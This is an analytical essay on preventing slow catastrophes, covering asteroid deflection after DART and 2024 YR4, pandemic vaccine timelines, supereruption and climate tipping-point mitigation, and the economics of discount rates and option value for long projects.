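On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its 580 kg DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. Hitting a moon helped because its orbit took only 11 hours 55 minutes, so telescopes could measure the effect within weeks.

DART's impact with Dimorphos, at 6.1 km/s, shortened the asteroid's orbital period by about 33 minutes, more than models had predicted, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). Greenwood (2026) mistakenly writes in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* that the orbit "slowed down". The head-on collision braked Dimorphos, which made it drop into a tighter orbit that takes less time to complete.

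By the same reasoning as before, the 33-minute change is 4.6% of the original period, and the change in speed is a third of that, or 1.5%. Dimorphos was moving around Didymos at about 17 cm/s, so DART changed its speed by roughly 0.27 cm/s. DART's own momentum accounts for only about 0.08 cm/s if Dimorphos has the density of typical asteroid rock. The rest came from debris that flew backwards out of the crater and pushed the asteroid the other way. Engineers call the ratio of the total push to the spacecraft's own push β, and here it is more than three.

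Changing an asteroid's speed by 0.27 cm/s would move it by one Earth radius in about 25 years. DART therefore proved a method that would suit an asteroid of this size if astronomers found it decades before impact. If there were less time, a heavier or faster spacecraft could push the asteroid harder. The largest spacecraft that Barbee and colleagues considered for 2024 YR4 would carry about 70 times DART's momentum.

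A harder push may break the asteroid, however, and leave several pieces on course for Earth. As a working limit, Barbee and colleagues cap the change in the asteroid's speed at one tenth of its escape speed, the speed at which loose material leaves for good. Dimorphos has an escape speed of about 9 cm/s, and DART changed its speed by about 3% of that, well within the limit.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft got the first close look at the result in November 2026, when it reached the pair after a two-year journey. According to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), the side that DART struck is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid, while the boulder fields elsewhere look unchanged. Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards Earth, but it now tumbles chaotically. Hundreds of boulders are circling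 the two asteroids. ESA describes them as a few metres across, while Naomi Murdoch, a planetary scientist quoted by Astronomy Now, says they range from the size of a football to the size of a washing machine.

Dimorphos stayed in one piece, so the first test was consistent with the working limit. But a push at only a third of the limit reshaped an entire side, which suggests that the asteroid is a loose pile of rubble with very little strength. It would be risky to assume that such a body would stay whole under a push three times harder. Hera should move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the asteroid's interior. A good measurement of the asteroid's mass would also settle the value of β, which mission designers need to choose the size of a spacecraft.

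### The rise and fall of the odds for 2024 YR4

The ATLAS survey discovered 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chance of impact passed 1% in late January, and that on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notification of a possible impact. The chance peaked at about 3% on 18 February. Bright moonlight had just stopped observations for about a week, and by then the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed some of the world's largest telescopes to follow it. Within days, their measurements ruled out an impact with Earth.

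Before an asteroid narrowly misses Earth, the estimated odds of impact normally climb and then collapse, which can look like indecision. Astronomers begin with a wide range of possible paths, and the chance of impact is the share of that range that Earth covers. As new measurements narrow the range, Earth's share grows until the range no longer includes Earth, and then it drops to zero. Of a hundred asteroids that reached a 3% chance of impact, about three would go on to hit.

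We can calculate the chance that the asteroid will hit the Moon from published figures. When the asteroid faded from view in 2025, its predicted position on a line through the Earth–Moon system had a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The band that would hit the Moon lay 8,500 to 11,100 km from the middle of the prediction. A normal distribution gives about a 4% chance of falling in that band, which matches the official estimate.

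Ground telescopes could not see the asteroid again until 2028. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report finding it two years sooner with the James Webb Space Telescope, during two short windows in February 2026. It was the faintest near-Earth object ever detected. The new positions cut the standard deviation to 720 km and left the Moon about 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km, and the paper also rules out any collision with Earth for the next hundred years. NASA (2026) pointed out that astronomers now knew the asteroid's path more precisely, but the path itself had not changed.

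If the asteroid had still threatened the Moon or Earth, those two years would have mattered a great deal. Barbee and colleagues looked at when spacecraft could leave for the asteroid and how long they would take to build. Deflection would have required a nuclear device on a spacecraft that could match the asteroid's speed, and such spacecraft usually take at least five years to develop. The alternative was to break the asteroid into pieces no more than 10 metres across, using either a nuclear device or a heavy spacecraft that hit it at high speed. The last column below subtracts five years for deflection and four and a half years for the other missions, which is the time the same study allows for a high-speed impactor.

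| Mission to 2024 YR4 | Launch dates | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deflection | Late 2028 only | Late 2023 |
| Nuclear break-up | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Spring 2027 |
| Break-up by high-speed impact | April 2030 to April 2032 | Autumn 2027 |

The latest start date for deflection was about a year before anyone saw the asteroid. The other two dates were before June 2028, when ground telescopes would have picked it up again. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for earlier images of the asteroid, calls 2028 "inappropriately late" to prepare a deflection mission. Governments that waited for certainty would have had to build a spacecraft in less than four years or do nothing.

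2024 YR4 is too small to threaten civilisation, but an object of its size could devastate a city, and it illustrates a growing problem. New instruments such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will find many more asteroids tens of metres across, and most fade from view soon after discovery. De Wit and colleagues expect follow-up observations to be in short supply. Without them, a dangerous asteroid could remain listed with a few per cent chance of impact while the launch dates for a mission to it passed.

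### An epidemic that doubles every week

If cases double every d days, they multiply by 2^(t/d) in t days. With a doubling time of a week, they multiply by 2^(100/7), or about 20,000, in 100 days, so a hundred infections would become two million. At that pace, the number of infections would equal the world's population after about six months. Real epidemics slow down before then because they run out of people to infect, but a vaccine that arrived after eleven months would have missed the main wave.

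When a threat grows exponentially, extra capacity to respond adds surprisingly little time. Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases, doubling every week, and health workers can trace the contacts of 1,000. The outbreak will exceed their capacity in 23 days. Training ten times as many tracers, enough for 10,000 cases, adds only another 23 days. Slowing the spread helps much more. If distancing and testing stretch the doubling time to two weeks, cases rise 140-fold in 100 days instead of 20,000-fold.

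Covid-19 vaccines took much longer to test than to create. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer 65 days later, on 16 March. But the large trials that tested whether vaccines worked did not begin until late July. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, about 326 days after the genome was published. The official global death toll was above 150,000 100 days after publication and nearly 1.5 million by the time of the authorisation.

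In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines, drugs and tests ready within 100 days of the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley and colleagues (2024) used a model to estimate that a vaccine ready on that schedule would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. This counterfactual estimate depends on how quickly factories could have supplied the doses, but it is hard to doubt that an earlier vaccine would have saved lives.

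The choice of starting point also matters. WHO declared the Covid emergency on 30 January 2020, 19 days after the genome was published. An outbreak that doubles weekly would grow more than sixfold in that time, and measuring from the declaration leaves out that growth.

The hardest part of vaccine development to shorten is testing whether the vaccine works, because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants and reached its main result after 170 of them had caught Covid. If an outbreak is small or well contained, cases come in slowly. The 100 Days Mission therefore moves most of the development time to before the outbreak, through work such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and agreeing on trial plans. Regulators would then have to accept less direct evidence for the first doses, such as antibody levels and results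 from related vaccines.

Recent outbreaks suggest that this can work for viruses that scientists already know. Rwanda began vaccinating health workers nine days after it declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024, and in early 2025 Uganda started a vaccine trial against the Sudan type of Ebola four days after declaring an outbreak. Both vaccines were still experimental, but researchers had already spent years developing them. As of 2026, no manufacturer has taken a vaccine for a newly discovered virus from genome to authorisation in 100 days.

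Political decisions have made the target harder to reach. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Moderna's 65 days depended on the same technology. WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing virus samples to a later annex, and a 100-day programme cannot begin without a sample or a genome.

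### Forecasting an eruption and acting after one

Volcanologists watch for earthquakes, swelling ground and changes in escaping gas, which can show that magma is moving. This worked well at Pinatubo in the Philippines. After steam explosions began on 2 April 1991, scientists brought in instruments and raised the alert in steps. Tens of thousands of people had left by the main eruption on 15 June. Ten weeks of warning was more than enough because an evacuation takes days.

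The same signs can also appear without an eruption following. In the early 1980s the ground at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, rose by almost two metres and the authorities moved about 40,000 people out of Pozzuoli, but the volcano did not erupt. By contrast, Ontake in Japan was at the lowest alert level in 2014 when a steam-driven explosion killed 63 people, and the clearest signal had come about ten minutes earlier. Monitoring is much better at detecting that a volcano has become restless than at predicting when it will erupt or how large the eruption will be. Much of the preparation for a supereruption would therefore have to begin without a forecast.

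A few scientists have asked whether anything could limit the cooling once a supereruption had started. There would be some time, because sulphur dioxide takes weeks to turn into sulphuric acid droplets, which then stay in the stratosphere for a year or more. But a remedy would have to work within months to save the next harvest.

One idea is for aircraft to spray material that makes the acid droplets clump together and fall, but no existing fleet could deliver enough of it after a supereruption. By some estimates, a past Yellowstone supereruption released about 100 times as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo, or around 2 billion tonnes, which would form about 3 billion tonnes of acid. If each tonne of material removed ten tonnes of acid, a generous guess, aircraft would have to lift 300 million tonnes. At 20 tonnes a flight, that means 15 million flights into the stratosphere, or about 41,000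 a day for a year. Nobody has tested the method on even a small eruption.

Another idea is to leave the droplets in place and add gases that trap heat. Fuglestvedt, Samset and Shine (2014), in *Counteracting the climate effects of volcanic eruptions using short-lived greenhouse gases*, used a climate model to test this for an eruption three times the size of Pinatubo. Xu, Ribar and colleagues (2023), in *Possible Mitigation of Global Cooling due to Supervolcanic Eruption*, extended the idea to supereruptions, which might cool the planet by about 1 °C a year. They found carbon dioxide and methane unsuitable, in part because carbon dioxide would keep heating the planet for centuries after the volcanic cooling ended. In their simple climate model, certain fluorinated gases could offset most of the cooling if people released billions of tonnes of them.

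Making that much gas is the main obstacle. One billion tonnes of methyl fluoride, one of the gases Xu and colleagues suggest, contains as much fluorine as about 1.1 billion tonnes of fluorspar, the mineral that supplies most of the world's fluorine. Mines produce only about 10 million tonnes of fluorspar a year. At that rate, producing the gas would take more than a century, so production would have to start long before any sign of an eruption. Warming gases would also not restore the sunlight that crops need, and their effect on rainfall and the ozone layer is uncertain.

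Both ideas could make matters worse, and the pressure to try something during a catastrophe would be enormous. Cassidy and colleagues argue for research now partly because the alternative is a rushed attempt during an eruption, with little study and no agreed rules. Small experiments and better models could at least rule out the worst options in advance. Current evidence doesn't justify including either method in emergency plans.

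### Crossing a climate threshold and coming back

Some parts of the climate system have a tipping point, a level of warming beyond which change reinforces itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which makes it melt faster. Because prevention is slow, action to save such a system has to start well before warming reaches the tipping point.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, showed that a system can cross a tipping threshold temporarily without tipping. They ran simple models of tipping systems in which warming rose above the threshold and later fell back to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The systems avoided tipping if the time above the threshold was short compared with their own response time. Such a system is like a ball resting in a shallow bowl. Crossing the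 threshold removes one side of the bowl and the ball starts to roll out, but if it rolls slowly enough, the side can return in time to keep it in.

The mathematics gives a simple limit for small overshoots. Close to a tipping point, many systems obey the same equation, τ dx/dt = r + x². Here x is the state of the system, r is how far conditions are beyond the threshold and τ is the response time, all in suitable units. If r rises to a peak R and falls again along a parabola, staying above zero for a time t, the system recovers only if

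R × t² < 4τ²

Doubling the time above the threshold therefore cuts the tolerable peak to a quarter. A system that can just survive a peak of 0.4 °C over the threshold during a century-long overshoot can survive only 0.1 °C during a two-century overshoot. The tolerable peak also increases with the square of the system's response time, so a system that reacts ten times more slowly can endure the same peak for ten times as long. The formula becomes unreliable for large overshoots and for systems in which several processes interact.

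*Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) used two detailed ice-sheet models and found a threshold between 1.7 and 2.3 °C of global warming. In the simulations, most of the ice survived even a peak of 6 °C or more if warming fell below 1.5 °C within a few centuries.

This slack is useful only if people can bring the temperature down again, which also takes time. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, and removing it should cool the planet by roughly as much. Lowering the temperature by half a degree would then mean removing about 1.1 trillion tonnes, more than 25 years of present emissions. At 10 billion tonnes a year, that would take 110 years, counted from when the world stopped adding to the total. People now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing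 forests.

The threshold may also be lower than the models suggest. Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, reviewed evidence from past warm periods, recent measurements and models, and concluded that a safe level of warming for the ice sheets is probably 1 °C or less. If they are right, the overshoot has already begun, and a return to 1.5 °C would not end it. Because the ice responds slowly, people would still have time to act, but they would have to cool the planet much further than governments now plan.

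Systems that respond quickly to warming leave no extra time to act. Corals can bleach and die after weeks of unusually hot water. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts the central estimate of the threshold for warm-water reefs at 1.2 °C of global warming. The world has already passed that level, and reefs are dying on a large scale.

Ice sheets change slowly, which leaves time for a late rescue but also makes the damage long-lasting if the rescue fails. Once ice loss becomes self-sustaining, it continues for centuries even if warming stops, and in Greenland it would eventually raise the sea by about seven metres. The ice would not grow back at the temperature where it began to collapse, because its lowered surface would sit in warmer air, so people would have to cool the climate well below the original threshold. Even if temperatures passed the threshold and fell again in time to save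 the ice sheet, the sea could rise by up to several metres before the ice recovered, according to simulations by Bochow and colleagues.

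## What a slow project is worth: risk removed and discounting

A preventive project that takes centuries may be worth starting even though the disaster could come first. The project can reduce the risk while under way, and it eliminates the risk once complete. Its value depends heavily on how early the protection arrives and on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down future benefits.

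### The risk that remains during the work

If a disaster has a constant hazard rate λ and a project lowers that rate evenly to zero over T years, the rate averages λ/2 during the work, so people still face half the risk of those T years. The plan to cool Yellowstone's magma would take 16,000 years to drain the heat of one great eruption, and the USGS puts the hazard rate at one in 730,000 a year. Over that time, the chance of an eruption is about 2.2% without the project and about 1.1% with it, if the hazard falls evenly. If the cooling gave no protection until the last year, people would face the full 2.2%.

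Without discounting, this slowness hardly matters in the long run. Reducing the risk evenly over 16,000 years loses 8,000 years' worth of protection compared with an instant fix, but over a million years it would still prevent 99.2% as many eruptions. If all centuries count equally, whether the project works matters much more than how long it takes.

### Adding a discount rate

With a discount rate of r, a benefit that arrives t years from now counts for e^(−rt) of its full value. At 1% a year, $100 in a century is worth $37 today, and $100 in a thousand years is worth less than half a cent.

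Write L for the loss the disaster would cause. The expected loss is then λL a year, and the value of a slow project follows in three steps:

1. An instant fix saves an expected λL every year from now on. A benefit of $1 a year forever is worth 1/r dollars today, or $100 at a rate of 1%. The instant fix is therefore worth λL/r.
2. Each year of work on a slow project removes 1/T of the hazard for good. The part removed in year s is worth 1/T of an instant fix, multiplied by e^(−rs) because it starts s years late.
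3. Adding up e^(−rs) over all the years from 0 to T gives (1 − e^(−rT))/r. Dividing by T gives the value of the whole project as a share of the value of an instant fix:

(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If all the protection comes at the end, the whole fix simply starts T years late, and the share is e^(−rT).

| Completion time | Even progress, at 1% | All at the end, at 1% | Even progress, at 0.1% | All at the end, at 0.1% |
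|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | 37% | 95% | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 0.005% | 63% | 37% |
| 16,000 years | 0.6% | effectively zero | 6% | 0.00001% |

At a 1% discount rate, a thousand-year project that reduces the hazard steadily is worth about 2,200 times as much as one that gives no protection until it is finished. The first century of work provides 63% of the steady project's value, and all the work after the fifth century adds less than 1%. The completion date therefore matters much less than how soon the hazard starts to fall.

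This assumes a cumulative measure. If people abandoned such a project after a century, it would still be worth 6.3% of an instant fix. A maintained measure that made the same progress and then lost it all would be worth only 2.6%.

### Yellowstone in dollars

Suppose a great eruption at Yellowstone would cost $50 trillion, somewhat under half of the world's yearly output. If the chance of one is 1 in 730,000 each year, the expected loss is about $68 million a year. At a discount rate of 1%, removing the risk instantly would be worth $6.8 billion, while cooling that reduced it steadily to zero over 16,000 years would be worth 0.6% of that, or about $43 million. At 0.1%, the instant fix would be worth $68 billion and the slow cooling about $4.3 billion.

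Cutting the discount rate by a factor of ten makes the project a hundred times more valuable, because a lower rate raises the value of permanent protection and also lessens how much delay reduces the project's value. The study's first outlay was $3.46 billion, which is about 80 times the project's value at a 1% discount rate but less than its value at 0.1%. The project's value equals the outlay at a rate of about 0.11%.

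That comparison understates the project's cost, because the plan needs a new ring of power stations every fifty years. At a 0.1% discount rate, the series of rings would cost about $71 billion in present value, even at the study's very low price. Electricity sales would be worth far more than the protection. The study's expected sales of $3.1 billion a year would exceed the entire value of the protection, at the same discount rate, in less than eighteen months.

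The $50 trillion also leaves out deaths. If an eruption killed a billion people and a government valued each life at $1 million, the total loss would be 21 times as large. The protection would then be worth about $900 million at a 1% discount rate and $90 billion at 0.1%. The $90 billion would cover the cost of the rings without any electricity sales.

The hazard rate is doubtful, and the assumption of steady progress is generous. If the danger disappeared only once the cooling was complete, the original $4.3 billion would fall to about $7,700.

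At a discount rate of 0.1%, the project is also not worthwhile if the wells have more than about a 1 in 12,000 chance of triggering an eruption early in the work. At 1%, the limit is about 1 in 1.2 million. Counting deaths does not relax these limits, because it increases the harm from a triggered eruption and the benefit of preventing one by the same factor.

Faster measures are worth more under the same formula. Suppose food reserves took ten years to build and reduced the harm from every supereruption in the world by a tenth. With a return period of 17,000 years and the same $50 trillion loss, the reserves would be worth about $28 billion at a 1% discount rate, before subtracting upkeep costs. That is roughly 650 times the value of cooling Yellowstone.

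### The Ramsey formula

Most governments that set a discount rate from principles start with a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

r = δ + μg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted simply because it is in the future. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

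The formula therefore includes two reasons for discounting. The growth term reflects the expectation that future people will be richer and so will need the money less. Pure time preference would apply even if they were no better off than people today.

Freeman and Groom (2026) recalculated the British discount rate for the Treasury in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. The old rate of 3.5% combined 0.5% for δ, 1 for μ and 2% for growth (g), plus 1% for catastrophes and other risks. Freeman and Groom lowered growth to 1.5% and raised μ to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of severe economic disasters is a reason to save more for the future. The result was 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice. Finally, they added 1% because most public projects yield more when the economy is doing well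 and people need the benefits least.

Protection against disasters has the opposite pattern. A pandemic programme yields most when people are sick and poorer than usual. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to people whose income has halved. Freeman and Groom therefore recommended a discount rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, subtracting 0.5% instead of adding 1%.

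Economic growth also enlarges what a disaster could destroy. If the loss grows in line with consumption per person, the effective discount rate for a prevention project is r − g, or δ + (μ − 1)g. When μ is 1, growth cancels out and only pure time preference remains. Freeman and Groom's values for δ, μ and g give a rate of 0.875%. At that rate, cooling Yellowstone is worth about $56 million. The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used 0.1% for δ and 1 for μ. Those figures would bring the project's value back to $4.3 billion. Most of that gap comes from the choice of δ.

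### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey himself thought it indefensible to value enjoyment less merely because it comes later. At a pure time preference (δ) of 0.5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 150 deaths a thousand years from now. People born later have done nothing to make their lives matter less, so many philosophers and some economists conclude that δ should be zero, apart from a small allowance for the chance that nobody will be alive then.

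Defenders of a positive rate point out that a zero rate, which counts every generation equally, could require the present generation to give up a very large share of its income when investment pays a good return, even though its descendants will be richer. People also clearly care more about themselves and their children than about strangers in the distant future, and some economists think a democratic government should respect that preference.

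Observed behaviour gives no clear discount rate for policy to follow. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a benefit twenty years away would be worth about 0.3% of its full value. Economists who fit models to whole economies typically use about 5% a year.

The objection about extreme sacrifice is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary saving. A higher μ already limits what poor generations owe to rich ones, and the survivors of a supereruption would be poor. The case for a δ close to zero is therefore strongest for the hazards that slow projects are meant to prevent, but it does not oblige anyone to fund a project with little chance of working.

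In practice, economists still disagree widely about the discount rate. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, contrasts the economist Nicholas Stern's rate of about 1.1% with 5%, the top of the range the US government once used to value climate damage. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now is worth $335 billion today at 1.1% and less than $8 billion at 5%.

Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5%, arguing that good evidence is scarce and that experts broadly support that figure. The Treasury's earlier guidance had asked officials to test very long projects with δ at zero as well. Freeman and Groom advised dropping that test and instead publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. This would give officials one clear answer, but it could also hide how much the result for a very long project depends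 on the disputed value of δ.

### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

If nobody knows the right discount rate, people should calculate the present value of a benefit under each plausible rate and average the results. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that averaging the rates themselves gives too little weight to the distant future.

Suppose the true discount rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability, and never changes. A pound due in 100 years is worth 37p today at 1% and less than 1p at 5%. The average is about 19p, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint. For a pound due in 1,000 years, the equivalent rate is 1.1%. Over long periods the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average, so the equivalent rate falls towards the lowest possible rate.

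This makes a large difference to slow projects. If the right discount rate for Yellowstone is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, the cooling is worth $43 million at 1% and $4.3 billion at 0.1%, for an average of about $2.2 billion. Using the midpoint rate of 0.55% would give only about $140 million.

Christian Gollier, a French economist, noticed a puzzle in this reasoning. One can calculate how much today's money would grow to by the future date, instead of converting future benefits into today's money. A pound invested for 100 years grows to £2.72 at 1% and £148 at 5%. The average is about £76, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3%, so the same uncertainty now seems to push the rate up.

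Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Both calculations ignore how much people need the money in each case. Returns are usually high when the economy grows quickly and people become rich, so those enormous gains are worth less to them than they appear. Once both calculations account for this, they give the same answer, and the long-run discount rate falls if the uncertainty is lasting.

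How far the long-run discount rate falls depends on whether changes in growth last. If growth only fluctuates from year to year, good and bad years largely cancel out and the rate barely falls. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too small and short-lived to lower the rate much. They found a substantial decline only when they allowed for the possibility of a long period of slower growth. They estimate that the rate before adjustment for risk falls by 0.75 percentage points over a century and hardly at all after that. Weitzman's argument is therefore sound, but the British data do not support letting the rate fall almost to zero.

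### Official rates in 2026

The UK changed its discount rates on 28 October 2026, in an update to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the guide that departments must follow when proposing significant spending. According to the University of York (2026), the main rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom's figures for later decades therefore indicate the new approach, but the Treasury may not have adopted all of them. The old rates below appear in *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, guidance for flood and coastal defence projects.

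| Years from now | UK before 28 October 2026 | Recommended for standard projects | Recommended for social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Value today of £100 in year 125 | £2.70 | £4.50 | £28 |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row, so a benefit in year 125 is discounted at all three rates in turn. The cut in the main rate changes the value of such a benefit moderately. Classifying a project as social insurance makes it worth about six times as much as an ordinary project with the same expected benefits, which gives departments a strong reason to argue for that classification. Freeman and Groom would allow it only in exceptional cases and with the Treasury's consent.

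Freeman and Groom recommend no fixed discount rate beyond 125 years. The 2003 Green Book gradually lowered the rate to 1% for benefits more than 300 years away, but over such periods the effect of a small error in the rate grows too large. An error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the value of a benefit by 3% over thirty years, by a factor of 2.7 over a thousand years and by a factor of about nine million over 16,000 years. For projects this long, such as decommissioning nuclear sites, Freeman and Groom want officials to set out directly how the project would affect people's wellbeing in different possible futures.

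Official discounting practice is far from supporting the Yellowstone project. Even if the most generous rate, 0.75%, were extended to every year, the cooling would be worth about $76 million, roughly one forty-fifth of the first outlay.

American rates are higher. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, adopted a rate of 2% that declined in the long run. An executive order in January 2025 directed it to withdraw that guidance and restore the 2003 version, which uses both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects the return on government debt, and the 7% rate reflects the return on private investment before tax. $100 in year 125 is worth about $2.50 today at 3% and about 2 cents at 7%.

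The 2003 guidance lets agencies add a lower, positive discount rate when a rule has important effects on future generations, but they must still report results at 3% and 7%. Discounting at 7% treats protection against disasters like a typical business investment, although protection is most valuable when business investments do badly. The 7% rate is a poor guide to the value of preventing a catastrophe more than a few decades away.

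### When extinction risk makes people impatient

The chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy a benefit is one of the few reasons for pure time preference that almost everyone accepts. The economists Growiec and Prettner argue that it has a perverse result, because people who believe the risk of extinction is higher discount the future more and so want to invest less in preventing extinction.

The model gives each person a constant yearly chance m of dying individually, and humanity a constant yearly chance M of dying out. People in the model have no other reason to discount. A selfish person's discount rate is about m + M, because either event would end their life. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can treat births as a replacement for deaths. If the population is stable, individual deaths cancel out and the discount rate is M, because having children does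 not protect a family against extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the problem at the level of the gene. A child carries only about half of each parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss from deaths. The table uses a yearly death risk of 1.25%, which corresponds to an average life of 80 years.

| Whose benefit counts | Discount rate if M is 0.1% | Discount rate if M is 1% |
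|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | 1.35% | 2.25% |
| A family line or society of stable size | 0.1% | 1% |
| A gene, if births replace half of what deaths remove | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The added risk raises every discount rate by 0.9 percentage points, but the proportional increase is much larger for people who care about their descendants. In a society that looks ahead, the rate rises tenfold. The extinction term in the discount rate comes from uncertainty about when extinction will happen. If everyone knew the date, the model's discount rate before then would not include this term.

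This part of the argument is sound, and it applies to any investment that pays off only if people survive. But the model does not include spending on prevention. Growiec and Prettner conclude that impatience weakens prevention because they treat prevention like any other long-term investment, one that does not affect the risk of extinction. They make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI. That exception is very large, because the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk.

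A planner who can change M has to compare the future with and without the measure. Suppose each year of human survival is equally valuable and there is no other discounting. With a constant risk M, humanity can expect to survive for about 1/M more years, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% and 100 years at 1%. The value of prevention then depends on the kind of measure:

| Measure | Expected years gained if M is 0.1% | Expected years gained if M is 1% |
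|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points forever | 111 | 1 |
| Remove all risk for one year | 1 | 1 |
| Remove all risk for a century, after which the risk is 0.01% a year in any case | 960 | 6,400 |

The first row shows the paradox. A small permanent cut in risk achieves little if a much larger danger remains, because humanity will probably not survive long enough to benefit. In the second row, a higher risk makes the measure more likely to save humanity but shortens the future it saves, and the two effects cancel out. In the third row, the danger is temporary and a long future follows, so a higher risk makes prevention far more valuable.

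The argument is therefore strongest against slow projects that address one small hazard among many. If humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.1% a year from other causes, it has about one chance in nine million of surviving the 16,000 years it would take to cool Yellowstone. Adding that risk to a discount rate of 0.1% reduces the value of the cooling from $4.3 billion to about $1.1 billion. But a higher estimate of the risk is usually a reason to do more when a measure quickly removes a large danger.

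Growiec and Prettner also suggest that their result explains why societies spend so little on prevention. They note that governments mostly behave as if the risk of extinction were about zero. If so, impatience caused by fear of extinction cannot explain much of the present neglect, although it might matter if governments took the risk seriously.

### Why large catastrophes have to be judged together

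A government faces many possible catastrophes at once, and preventing one changes the value of preventing the rest. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that a government should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own.

In their model, a catastrophe permanently destroys part of what people consume, and preventing it costs a fixed share of consumption forever. Suppose μ is 2 and there are two equally bad catastrophes. People would give up 50% of their consumption to be safe from either one while the other remained, and preventing each costs 40%, so each project is worth doing by itself. But once people have removed the first threat, they would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to remove the second, which is less than the 40% it costs.

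People value the second project less because the first has made them safer. While both threats exist, people expect to be poorer on average, and protection matters most to those who may become poor. Removing one threat improves their prospects and makes the other easier to bear.

The effect almost disappears for small problems. If people would give up 1% of their consumption to remove either of two threats alone, they would still give up 0.99% to remove the second after removing the first. A government can therefore assess a flood wall separately from other projects, and the same is true of the first outlay for Yellowstone, which is about 0.003% of the world's yearly output. But it would need to compare a programme costing several per cent of national income with all the other large programmes.

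Extinction risks interact in the opposite way, because surviving one danger is more valuable if the others will not kill everyone soon afterwards. Suppose humanity faces two separate extinction risks of 0.1% a year each, and discounts the future at 0.1% a year for other reasons. Its future is then worth as much as about 333 years at full value. Removing one risk raises that to 500 years, a gain of 167, and removing the second raises it to 1,000, a gain of 500. If two agencies each assessed one risk on the assumption that the other would remain, their estimates would add up to only half of what they could achieve together.

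## Acting early or waiting to learn more

A government that has worked out what a project is worth still has to decide when to start it. If it waits, it may learn more about the danger and avoid wasting money, but it may also miss its last chance to act. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly in relation to forests, dams and climate change.

### Permanent damage and the value of an open choice

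Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares doing something now with never doing it, and ignores the possibility of deciding later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, identified this flaw.

Suppose clearing a forest for farms is certain to earn 10. The forest itself is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18, and nobody yet knows which. Its average value is 9, so the usual method favours clearing it. But if people wait until they know the forest's value, they can clear it if it is worth 0 and keep it if it is worth 18. They then get 10 or 18 with equal odds, an average of 14. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay loses more than 4 in farm income.

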